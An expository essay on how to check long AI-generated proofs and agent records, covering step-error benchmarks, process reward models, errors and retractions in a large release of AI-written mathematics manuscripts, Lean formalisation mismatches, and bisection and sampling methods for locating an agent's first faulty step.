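On the hardest problems, about half of the correct answers came with a flawed derivation. This matters to someone who needs the proof, though it may not to someone who needs only the answer. Omni-MATH solutions average about eight steps. If steps failed independently, a validity of 48.2% would correspond to a per-step accuracy of about 91%, which would sound respectable if reported alone.

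Most first errors came early. A large proportion fell within the first four steps in GSM8K and MATH, and between the second and sixth steps in the two harder sets. First errors come early even when every step is equally risky, so this pattern is a weaker reason to read from the top than it seems. If each step has a 1% chance of error, the first error falls at step $t$ with probability $0.99^{t-1}\cdot 0.01$, which is largest at step 1. Half of all flawed 200-step proofs would have their first error by step 57. But reading the first 20 steps would catch an error 18% of the time, the same as reading 20 random steps.

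Dividing the number of first errors at each step by the number of solutions still correct when they reached it would show whether early steps are riskier. The positions of the first errors in the harder sets hint that the risk varies, since a constant risk would put the most first errors at the first step. Opening steps may be safer because many only restate the problem or recall a formula.

The solutions in ProcessBench average fewer than nine steps, far fewer than a research-level proof has. DeltaBench, a dataset by He and colleagues, has 1,236 longer records from mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, averaging 16 sections and about 4,400 tokens (word fragments). Annotators labelled every faulty section, not only the first, so DeltaBench could in principle be used to measure both the accuracy of individual sections and the validity of whole outputs. However, the researchers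 first used automatic checks to pick out records with probable errors, so its rates reflect that selection rather than model outputs in general.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025), a group of five datasets with expert annotations, comes close to measuring both. In one dataset, AI models wrote arguments for opposite answers to the same surgical questions, so half of the arguments defended the wrong answer. Two doctors then reviewed each sentence. Both found fault with only 25% of the 2,383 sentences, and both accepted 55%. An argument for the wrong operation can consist mostly of medically sound sentences. But because the researchers requested the wrong arguments, these results also don't show how often a model goes wrong unprompted. To measure both quantities, researchers would have to draw long outputs at random, label every step and judge each whole separately, and none of the four collections does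 all of this.

### How well models locate the error

A person would not have to sample steps if a program could reliably find the faulty one. Zheng and colleagues tested process reward models and also *critic models*, which are ordinary language models instructed to review a solution. They scored each model by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions, where it had to identify the faulty step, and its accuracy on correct ones. A model that approves everything scores zero. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini led with an average of 87.9 out of 100, GPT-4o scored 61.9, and the best process reward model, which they trained on PRM800K, scored 56.5.

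Math-Shepherd, a process reward model, scored only 31.5. Its developers labelled each step automatically by estimating how often solutions that continued from it reached the right answer. Zheng and colleagues point out that such labels mislead when faulty steps often lead to right answers, as they do on hard problems.

GPT-4 Turbo was the best critic among the models from 2024 and early 2025 tested on DeltaBench. It found on average 57% of the faulty sections in a record, and only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. It located the first error 57% of the time. The critics got worse as records grew longer, while the process reward models, which judge one section at a time, held steady at a lower level. DeepSeek-R1 did 36% worse at reviewing its own records than those of other models, which is a reason not to let a system review itself.

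Recognising that a solution is flawed is easier than identifying the flaw, and *FindTheFlaws* tested the two separately. For one dataset, experts edited flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions so that a non-specialist would believe them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 92% of the flawed solutions flawed but named the first error in only 65%. It also rejected 42% of the correct solutions, so part of its success came from a tendency to reject solutions whether or not they were flawed. On difficult medical questions, a single clinician recognised 44% of the flawed answers and gave the same reason as the reference expert in 34%.

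Even the location of an error is partly a matter of opinion. When the researchers gave a model the correct solution alongside the flawed one, it agreed with the experts about the first error in 74% of the science questions. The same gap between verdict and reasons appears in another of the datasets, on computer programs, where human annotators found problems in 323 of the 648 written arguments that reached the right verdict.

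Developers have since replaced the models behind all these scores, so the scores are not evidence of what current systems can do. More recent research still depends on good step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) introduces a step scorer and tests it on ProcessBench, where the scorer did 9.2% better than a conventional one trained in the same setup. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an older model trained on many more step labels, remained the strongest overall, and a scorer trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly.

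In October, *LeanPRM* (2026) proposed taking the labels from Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a formal proof. Earlier work had relied mostly on human annotators or the results of sampled continuations. One method, FoVer, had already used formal provers, but not for open-ended proofs.

### Turning step scores into one score

A process reward model scores each step, usually with its estimate of the probability that the step is correct. To accept or reject the whole solution, a reader needs a single number, and can get one by multiplying the step scores, taking the lowest, or calculating the share of steps that pass some threshold. The table applies all three methods to four invented solutions, with a threshold of 0.5.

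| Solution | Product | Minimum | Share of steps above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps, each at 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 100% |
| 10 steps, each at 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 100% |
| 20 steps, each at 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 100% |
| 200 steps, one at 0.13 and the rest at 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 99.5% |

The product is the probability that every step is correct, provided that the scores are accurate and steps fail independently. It does not distinguish the first solution from the last, although only the last has a single step that a person could read to check it. The minimum does distinguish them, but it ignores how the risk of error accumulates, so a 200-step proof can get the same score as a 10-step one. The rule in the September 2026 paper, which takes the first step below 0.5 as the error, accepts exactly those solutions whose minimum is at least 0.5. It would accept the third solution, although the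 product gives that solution a 12% chance of being valid. The share of good steps obscures both a single bad step and accumulated risk, and its 99.5% for the last solution would reassure most readers.

Lightman and colleagues compared the product of step scores with the minimum by having their model choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. With neutral steps counted as good, the product picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time and the minimum 77.6%. With neutral steps counted as bad, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%. The larger gap, 0.6 points, amounts to three problems, so the test doesn't favour either method. It also compares solutions to the same problem, which probably have similar lengths. The choice should matter more when comparing a short proof with a long one, because, as the researchers note, the product is slightly biased against solutions with many steps.

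The product of the step scores is also very sensitive to small errors in them. Lightman and colleagues found that their largest process model leaned slightly towards calling steps correct. If a scorer gives each of 200 steps 0.99 when the true figure is 0.98, the product is 13%, while the real chance of a valid proof is 1.8%. The minimum would be off by only 0.01, but it doesn't measure that chance.

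None of the three scores reflects a step's role in the solution. If the doubtful step in the last solution is a slip that the next line corrects, the solution may be valid but will still fail on the product and the minimum. The share of good steps will be 99.5% even if the conclusion depends on that step.

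## The single sign error in OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

The problems in those collections already had known answers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that claim to settle or advance open research problems. They are sorted into 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

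A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error in one had invalidated an argument there and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and an outdated citation among the changes, so some of the 14 may have contained no mathematical mistake.

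Reports differ on who found the sign error. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's later report credits outside experts. If OpenAI audited all 722 manuscripts, the others have at least passed some check, but they may not have been checked if an outside expert happened to open the right file.

In late November the number of withdrawals was still three, but people knew of more mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI proof checker that Liu counts among "our systems", found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Liu's references place these preprints in the October release. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after revision.

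### Why the corrections give no error rate

These corrections give an error rate of 0.4% (three of 722 manuscripts withdrawn), 2.4% (17 withdrawn or revised) or 100% (eleven of eleven). The first two rates count only the mistakes found so far, and nobody is known to have read the whole collection. For the third, the people behind OSVerify picked papers on central problems.

Other readers also chose manuscripts that interested them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and thought seven of them relevant. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 of the 372 groups, selected for the prominence of their problems. Xie used an AI system to read each one for new ideas and did not certify the proofs. Proofs for famous problems might be worse than those for obscure ones because the problems are harder, or better because OpenAI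 took more care over them. Nobody seems to have published a check of manuscripts drawn at random.

The three percentages also measure different things. A proof can contain a mistake that its author can quickly repair, a gap that nobody can repair, or a false conclusion. OpenAI could repair the mistakes in the eleven preprints, but the mistake in the three withdrawn manuscripts invalidated their conclusions. An auditor has to decide which of these problems count as flaws before drawing a sample.

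OpenAI's selection of 372 groups from about 4,000 problems is another reason for caution. Suppose the model failed on 3,600 of the problems but wrote a convincing false proof for one in a hundred of those. If none were filtered out, these 36 false results would make up about a tenth of the groups. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. He expects most of the released proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

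The nearest thing to a full audit covers an earlier, smaller release. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 assessments of the ten results OpenAI announced in August. They found no confirmed substantive error remaining in any principal result, although one specialist had asked for a major revision of one chapter. All ten results had Lean proofs, so the audit is only weak evidence about manuscripts without them.

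### Drawing 53 groups at random

An auditor could still draw the missing random sample from the fixed list of manuscripts published on 6 October. OpenAI logs corrections as new versions and keeps the old ones public, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Suppose she wants to claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of the 372 groups are flawed. Five per cent of 372 is 18.6, so the claim is false if 19 or more groups are flawed. The calculator formula from the first section, with $N = 372$ and $k = 19$, gives

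$$b \approx \left(372 - \frac{19-1}{2}\right)\left(1 - 0.05^{1/19}\right) \approx 52.95,$$

hence 53 groups. The exact probability of missing all 19 is then 4.98%. If all 53 groups are sound, she can make her claim.

Checking 53 groups means reading roughly 103 manuscripts, since the groups average about two each, and Xie notes that some manuscripts in the release run to 170 pages or more. The figure of 53 assumes that her referees recognise every flaw. If they recognise only half, she needs 108 groups.

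A referee who reads one of the two dependent manuscripts and trusts the borrowed construction will miss the sign error. A random sample of 103 manuscripts has a 37% chance of including at least one of the three, but only a 14% chance of including the one with the faulty argument. Sampling whole groups helps when the related manuscripts are in the same group, because the referee then reads the source along with the manuscripts that depend on it. Xie also records results that depend on other OpenAI manuscripts, so a referee has to follow such references wherever they lead.

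The 53 clean groups would not show that any manuscript outside the sample is correct. Up to 18 of the 319 unread groups, or about 6%, could still be flawed. If only one group in the release were flawed, the sample would miss it 86% of the time. A mathematician who wants to build on one theorem needs its whole proof to be valid, and has to read it or find someone who has.

### Checking statements instead of steps

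In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* checks every step of a proof and, bugs aside, rejects any faulty one, so nobody has to sample the steps. It would have rejected the sign error. But the kernel checks only the code, so a person has to check that the code expresses the theorem stated in the manuscript.

A Lean statement can fail to match a manuscript's claim because of one missing condition. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI manuscript whose result requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles. The Lean version omits the two-dimensional requirement, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. Dropping a condition from a theorem's assumptions gives a stronger theorem that still covers the original, but dropping it from the conclusion gives a weaker one, so the Lean proof no longer establishes the manuscript's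 claim.

The mismatch may also lie in a definition several files away. Qiu and colleagues mention a theorem about Brownian motion that depends on 227 linked items of code. A program called Lean Compass picks out 14 of them for a person to compare with the mathematics. A random sample of 14 would include a single wrong definition only 6% of the time. Reading the program's 14 can be enough because they determine what the theorem means, and the kernel has checked the proof built on them.

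Even a short statement is easy to get wrong. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers from that journal into Lean by hand. They reviewed each statement in depth and then ran three AI audits, using Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 again. The audits found nothing of mathematical significance in 32 papers. In seven, they found that the published theorem was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One of these theorems bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of $\log \ell$ but does not exclude $\ell = 1$, where $\log \ell$ is zero.

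In the remaining 11, the team's own Lean statement was wrong, although experts had written and reviewed it. That is 22% of the 50, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 36%. The team had started with the theorems that are easiest to state, and 36 of the 50 belong to the easiest of its five categories, so the rate may be higher for harder ones. The team fixed the mistakes before release, and nobody has found another since. By early October outsiders had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the statements. Those proofs don't rule out mistranslation, because a mistranslated statement can also be true.

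Browning and colleagues also report that Formal Conjectures, a public collection of 3,604 Lean statements, mostly of open problems, had received 511 fixes for mistranslations by 2 October 2026, or about one for every seven statements. This is not an error rate either, since one statement can need several fixes and nobody knows how many mistakes remain.

If each of the auditor's 372 groups has one main result, about 156 groups have a Lean proof and 216 do not. If she could trust the 156, she could sample only the other 216, and 31 clean groups instead of 53 would support the same claim about the whole release. At the Annals team's error rate, though, about 34 of the 156 Lean statements would be wrong. A wrong statement doesn't make the manuscript's theorem false, but it removes the reason for trusting the theorem unread. She would do better to have someone compare all 156 statements with their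 manuscripts, which takes far less time than checking the proofs. She would also need to check which result each Lean proof covers, because in five of Xie's 38 groups the initial survey found a proof only for a companion result.

AI systems can help with the comparison but still make many mistakes. Qiu and colleagues collected 197 pairs of a mathematical claim and its Lean version, 110 of them mismatched. The best of six models, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of the pairs correctly. Its scores imply that it missed 18 of the 110 mismatches and rejected 16 of the 87 faithful versions. If 22% of statements are wrong before the check, a statement that passes has about a 95% chance of being right. The true chance may be lower, because GPT-6 Astra supplied the reference labels and a human reviewed only the cases it was unsure of, so a mistake that both models made could count as a correct answer.

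### The Navier–Stokes statement

A month before the October release, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether their solutions always stay smooth, one of its seven prize problems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about ten thousand AI agents produced a proof in 88 hours and that formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. According to Liu, the Lean code is about 230,000 lines long.

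According to *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), the theorem concerns a fluid that starts at rest. A smooth outside force, acting only within a bounded region, can make the fluid's greatest speed grow without limit in a finite time, while its total energy stays bounded. The theorem addresses versions (C) and (D) of the official problem, which include such a force. It leaves open the versions without a force, which are what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) records that OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

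Even after Lean accepts a proof, a reader must compare the Lean statement with OpenAI's 166-page report, and the report's theorem with the question she wants answered. The second comparison is easy here because OpenAI was open about the force, but the first is harder. If the code defined "smooth" too loosely, for example, a rougher force would satisfy the definition, and Lean's kernel would accept a proof of a weaker theorem.

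Critics have disputed the first comparison. Liu mentions disagreements over whether the formal statement matches the informal one and over credit. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues in its subtitle that Lean verification "does not guarantee correct natural language proofs". This objection can hold even if the statements match. When an AI system translates a proof into Lean, it may fill a gap or take a different route, so the theorem can be true while the written proof is faulty. This is a problem for mathematicians who want to reuse the method, not just know whether the theorem is true.

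OpenAI denied the accusations about credit but does not seem to have published a reply to the claim about the statement. When *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* appeared in September, independent review was incomplete and the statements still had to be compared. The Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently" been solved and the proof needed checking, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

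The steps behind later claims are even harder to read. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Liu reports that Alpöge released it as Lean code, said to be about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note. At 1,000 lines a day, a person would need 47 years to read it. If Lean's kernel accepts the code, a person need only check the statement, the definitions it uses and any extra axioms, which are assumptions Lean accepts without proof. This works only if the whole proof is available. On the same day Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof of the Navier–Stokes result without a force, with 600,000 lines of Lean, but they had not released its numerical part by the time of Liu's notes.

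### When AI referees miss an error

More than half of the main results in the October release have no Lean proof, so someone still has to read their steps. AI systems can read all of them, but Liu describes several cases in which OSVerify found an error that repeated AI reviews had missed.

| Proof | Whose proof | Reviews that missed the error | Review that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manin constant conjecture, early draft | Chi, Liu and P. Nie | Twelve rounds with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | OSVerify, running on GPT-5.6 Sol |
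| A conjecture of Kamnitzer, first draft | Tang, with GPT-6 Pro | One by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | OSVerify |
| The same proof after repair | Tang, with GPT-6 Pro | Three by ChatGPT and Codex | OSVerify |
| Eleven OpenAI preprints | OpenAI | OpenAI's own internal review | OSVerify, running on GPT-6 Astra |

Liu has an interest in these results, having co-authored the Manin proof and helped develop OSVerify. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), which describes the eleven preprints, is not independent either, because it introduces OSVerify. Outside experts confirmed the mistakes in the OpenAI preprints, but the list contains only OSVerify's successes. An error that OSVerify missed and another reviewer caught would be unlikely to appear on it.

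The twelve rounds that missed the error in the Manin proof show how little repetition can add. If each round had an independent chance $s$ of catching the error, all twelve would miss it with probability $(1-s)^{12}$, which is below 5% whenever $s$ exceeds 22%. So either each round was very unlikely to catch this error or the rounds were not independent, perhaps because the models shared a blind spot. OSVerify caught it using an older model than some of the earlier reviewers, which suggests its procedure made the difference. One agent breaks the proof into pieces and proposes possible errors, and another judges each proposal separately as unreal, minor or substantial.

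Different reviewers sometimes catch errors that others miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together the systems caught 93. In the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. The test did not count false alarms, so a reviewer that flagged every paragraph would do well on it.

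False alarms matter for the October manuscripts too. *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (24tv.ua, 2026) reports that Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check one of the headline results. The model labelled the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Lee could conclude little from this without knowing how often the model gives the same verdict on correct proofs.

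OSVerify's developers therefore measured how many invalid proofs each method rejects when it may reject at most 5% of valid ones. They deliberately used weak models to imitate problems at the edge of a system's ability. On 94 solutions to research-level problems, a single AI judge could stay within the limit only by passing every solution. A vote among 16 judgements rejected 36% of the invalid proofs, and OSVerify rejected 58%. If half of the proofs are valid and OSVerify rejects 5% of those, a proof that passes has about a 69% chance of being valid.

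## Bisection and random sampling for the first faulty step in an agent's record

When a check fails, the next task is to find where the error began. Suppose the engineer's agent has finished a longer migration of 1,024 steps, and the account balances in the new database no longer add up to the old total. She already knows from the mismatch, without sampling any steps, that the record contains an error. She wants to find the first faulty step so that she can restore the database to its state just before that step and let the agent continue from there.

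If exactly one step is faulty and she reads the steps in random order, she needs about 512 checks on average, because the faulty step is equally likely to be anywhere in that order. Reading from the top takes as many. But if she has a saved copy of the database after every step, she can add up the balances in the copy made after step 512. If the total is wrong, the fault is in steps 1 to 512; otherwise it is in steps 513 to 1,024. Each check halves the number of candidates, so ten checks leave a single step, since $1{,}024 = 2^{10}$. This is *bisection*, which programmers use to find the change that broke a program. Doubling the length of the record adds one check to a bisection and an average of 512 to a search in random order.

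### When a spoiled record recovers

Each of the ten checks judges a *prefix*, meaning everything the agent did up to some point. Bisection is sure to find the first faulty step only if every prefix that extends a faulty one is also faulty, so that once the total is wrong, it stays wrong after every later step.

Throughout the search, the engineer tracks two points in the record, an earlier one where the total is right and a later one where it is wrong. When the two points are neighbours, the engineer has found a step that turned a right total into a wrong one. If the total never becomes right again, there is only one such step. Otherwise there are several, and the search can end at any of them.

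Suppose the agent makes errors at steps 100, 400 and 700, repairs the first at step 300 and the second at step 600, and never repairs the third. The total after step 512 is wrong, so the engineer looks in the first half, where her remaining nine checks lead her to step 100. She corrects it, and the migration still fails because of step 700. If the agent had not made the second error, the total after step 512 would have been right, and the same procedure would have led her to step 700 with no sign that step 100 had been wrong.

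Agents repair their own errors often enough for this to matter. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked every local error in 50 failed agent runs. They found 381, or between seven and eight per run, and identified one in each run as the critical error behind the failure. Of the other 331, the agent later repaired 205 (62%), 104 persisted to the end, and 22 stayed unrepaired but affected nothing.

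The engineer could ask whether a prefix *contains* an error, repaired or not. This question always satisfies the condition, because a longer prefix contains every error in a shorter one. Bisection would find the earliest error of any kind, but in records like these the agent often repairs that error later.

### What it costs to check a prefix

One database query can add up balances, but most records have no such total to check. If an agent has spent 512 steps researching a report, a reader may have to read all 512 to judge whether the work is still sound, and will find the fault along the way. Bisection then saves nothing. In a record of 1,024 steps, bisection takes ten prefix checks, while checking steps in order takes about 512 checks on average to reach the fault. Bisection therefore saves work only if checking a prefix takes less work than checking about 51 single steps.

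One way to test a prefix without reading it is to let the model continue from it and see whether it still reaches the right result. Researchers at Google used this idea in 2024 to build OmegaPRM, which labels steps for training process reward models without human labellers. Given a wrong solution to a problem with a known answer, the program cuts it at the midpoint and has a model write several continuations from there. If any of them reaches the right answer, the program treats the first half as sound and searches the second half in the same way. If none does, it searches the first half. With eight continuations per cut, a solution of 1,024 steps would need 80 continuations, compared with 8,192 for testing every step.

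The continuations can be long, though. If the error is at step 1, the cuts fall closer and closer to the start, and the model has to rewrite almost the whole solution each time. If each continuation runs to the original length, finding the error in a 1,024-step record takes 80 continuations totaling about 74,000 steps. An agent's continuations also have real effects, so the engineer would have to run them on copies of the database.

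The test can go wrong in both directions. A model that finishes correctly from a sound prefix only one time in five will fail eight times in a row about 17% of the time, and the search then moves to the wrong half. A spoiled prefix can also lead to a right answer, and the program then counts it as sound. Math-Shepherd's labels have the same weakness, as noted earlier. The search can therefore end later than the first mistake, at the step after which this model could no longer recover.

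Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, use fewer continuations. They define the root cause of a failure as the earliest step whose replacement can lead to success when the model rewrites the later steps. To avoid testing every step, they first run the model on the same problem until it succeeds once, which takes five attempts on average if it succeeds one time in five. They then compare the two runs and test replacements where the failed run differs from the successful one. The method works only on problems that the model can sometimes solve.

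### Checkers who answer wrongly

A reader working in random order who misjudges one sound step loses a little time. In a bisection, one wrong answer sends the search into a half that does not contain the fault. If each check is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are right with probability

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

The obvious remedy is to repeat each check and take the majority answer. With five checks at each point, the majority is right if at least three are:

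$$0.9^5 + 5\cdot 0.9^4\cdot 0.1 + 10\cdot 0.9^3\cdot 0.1^2 \approx 0.991,$$

and all ten majorities are right with probability $0.991^{10}$, or about 92%.

| Checks at each point | Majority is right | All ten points right | Checks in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% | 10 |
| 3 | 97.2% | 75% | 30 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 92% | 50 |
| 7 | 99.7% | 97% | 70 |

The engineer can stop at each point as soon as three answers agree, which gives the same 92% with about 33 checks on average. Even 50 checks is a tenth of what a search in random order needs. But the calculation assumes that repeated answers err independently, and five answers from one model about one prefix may all share a mistake, as the twelve AI reviews of the Manin proof seem to have done.

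Checking the result carefully at the end takes less work. If the search ends at step 300, that conclusion depends on the checker's answers that the database was right after step 299 and wrong after step 300. If both answers are true and a spoiled prefix stays spoiled, step 300 is the first faulty step, whatever mistakes the checker made elsewhere. The final check can also expose an early mistake. If the fault is at step 300 but the checker wrongly approves the state after step 512, every later check finds a wrong total and the search ends at step 513. Rechecking the state after step 512 then reveals the mistake.

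### The Who&When benchmark

Language models could in principle do the checking. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, using records of *multi-agent systems*, in which several AI agents take turns at a shared task. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 records of failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled most of the systems for the task, and these produced 126 records of five to ten steps. The other 58 records come from Magentic-One, a system designed by hand, and have up to 130 steps.

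For each record, three experts named the agent responsible and the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took them 84 hours, about 27 minutes per record, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels before discussing them. The definition is also loose, because it assumes that every step after the correction goes right. This always makes the earliest mistake decisive, even if the agents later repaired it, but the annotators' instructions told them to blame the agent who made the most serious mistake.

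Zhang and colleagues tried three methods, mainly with GPT-4o. *All at once* gives the model the whole record and has it identify the agent at fault and the faulty step. *Step by step* shows the model one step at a time and stops at the first step it labels a mistake. *Binary search* has the model choose the half of the record more likely to contain the critical mistake, then repeats the process on that half. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model was not given the right answer to the task.

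| Method | Agent, short records | Step, short records | Agent, long records | Step, long records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

Reading everything was best for naming the agent. All three methods were poor at naming the step, and on the short records they did worse than guessing. When the model was given the right answer to the task, the accuracy of step by step and binary search at naming the step rose to about 25% on the short records. Zhang and colleagues conclude that step by step is the best way to find the exact step, but on the long records it named five steps correctly and binary search named four.

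Binary search takes roughly six halvings to find one step in a 52-step record, which is about the average length of the long ones. A checker that picked the right half 64% of the time would get all six halvings right in 6.9% of records, which is the score in the table. The model's choice of half was therefore only somewhat better than a coin toss. Zhang and colleagues also gave the model a harder question than the engineer's. She tests whether a database's state is right, while the model has to compare all the mistakes in a stretch of text and guess which one mattered. After its first choice, the model also no longer sees the other half, which may contain the instruction that the agent later ignored.

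An approximate answer can still save a person time. On the long records, the step the model picked after reading the whole record was within five steps of the labelled one 43% of the time.

### What newer methods changed

Accuracy on Who&When has since risen a great deal. The table shows the percentage of faulty steps identified exactly by methods that were not given the correct answer to the task.

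| Method | Short records | Long records |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, GPT-4o (Zhang and colleagues) | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| One prompt to Claude Opus 4.6 (Qi and colleagues) | 46.8 | 27.6 |
| TrajDebug (Qi and colleagues) | 48.4 | 22.4 |
| FALAT, best result on each set (Rafi, Kim and colleagues) | 46.0 | 29.1 |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues) | 47.6 | 34.5 |

TrajDebug looks for statements in each step that contradict the task, the earlier record or the step itself. It then traces each error to see whether the agent repaired it and whether it affected the outcome. Only errors that still mattered at the end can be critical.

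*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first works out how the task ought to go without looking at the intermediate steps, so that the agent's own reasoning cannot mislead it. It then labels the links between suspicious steps to distinguish steps that introduced an error from those that only passed it on or corrected it. On the long records, its best version came within five steps of the labelled error 53% of the time. The eleven steps around its answer would therefore include the error about half the time, compared with 21% for eleven random steps from a 52-step record.

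*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOAP, which scores each step by how far a language model's internal representation of it departs from the patterns common in a collection of failed runs. The faulty steps in those runs are unlabelled, and SOAP doesn't ask a model to judge the steps. The step that scores worst is often a late one, because an early slip leads to error messages and failed retries that score worse than the slip itself. SOAP therefore passes part of each step's score back to the earlier steps that the model attended to when processing it. The method did use some labels, because it was tuned on a fifth of the labelled records. SOAP's reported result on long records comes from test sets of 29 records each, so one record changes the result by more than three points.

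Most of the improvement in the table comes from better models. Claude Opus 4.6 with a single prompt came within two points of TrajDebug on the short records and beat it on the long ones. Some of the gain might come from memorization, since Zhang and colleagues published the labels in 2025 and newer models may have been trained on them.

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the three original methods on longer records, from 1,243 failed web-research runs averaging 73 messages. With GPT-5.5, binary search found the exact step in 39.0% of them, the all-at-once method in 38.3% and the step-by-step method in 31.3%. Binary search was 0.7 percentage points better than the all-at-once method, but it needed about five calls to the model and three times as much text. Bisection helps little when a model can read the whole record at once, because the model has to reread part of the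 record before each choice.

If all five calls halved the remaining steps, each was right about 83% of the time, well above the 64% in 2025. Liang and colleagues' system, which uses three reviews with different instructions and a fourth that weighs them against the record, reached 44.9%. These scores may overstate the models' accuracy. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, suggested candidate errors to the annotators, and each record had only one annotator. The annotators also discarded about a quarter of the failed runs, some because no single step caused the failure.

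Liang and colleagues also tested whether finding the faulty step helps. They took 213 failed runs by one agent, went back to the step their system had identified as faulty, and gave the agent specific advice on what to do differently. This rescued 37 runs. Starting over rescued 20, and returning to the same step with only a general instruction to think again rescued 12. Returning to the identified step therefore rescued more runs than starting over only when the agent also got specific advice.

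For still longer records, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, told a model to challenge its first diagnosis and look for evidence it had not yet read. On 50 records with a median length of 286,000 tokens, four rounds raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false labels, from 0.471 to 0.608. Only asking it to reconsider gave 0.479, although GPT-5.5 gained as much from that as from the full method. On the short records of Who&When, the model had already read nearly everything, and further rounds often led it to abandon a correct answer.

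All these methods look for one decisive step, whereas Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, try to find every error in a record, using statistics on which kinds of error tend to follow which. They tested the method on TRAIL and MAST, two other collections of agent records, so its results are not in the table above. With one open model, accuracy in locating errors rose from 17% to 28% on TRAIL's question-answering runs but fell from 2.6% to 1.6% on its programming runs. The statistics came from all the annotated records, including the test records, which probably helped the scores.

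### Two parties and a weak referee

Bisection requires no judgement about meaning when two parties disagree about a computation. In *refereed delegation*, which Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed around 2011, a client without the resources to run a long program has two providers run it. If they return the same result, the client accepts it. If not, a referee determines which provider is wrong, using far less computing power than either of them.

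Each provider keeps a fingerprint of the computer's memory after every step, a short code that in practice differs whenever the memory does. For a program of 1,024 steps, the referee asks both providers for the fingerprint after step 512. If the two match, the first disagreement comes later, and if they differ, it comes at step 512 or earlier. Ten rounds of this leave one step where the providers agree about the memory before it but not after it. The providers give the referee the few pieces of memory that the step uses, with a proof that they match the agreed fingerprint. The referee then runs only that step to see whose fingerprint is right. A program of a billion steps takes 30 rounds.

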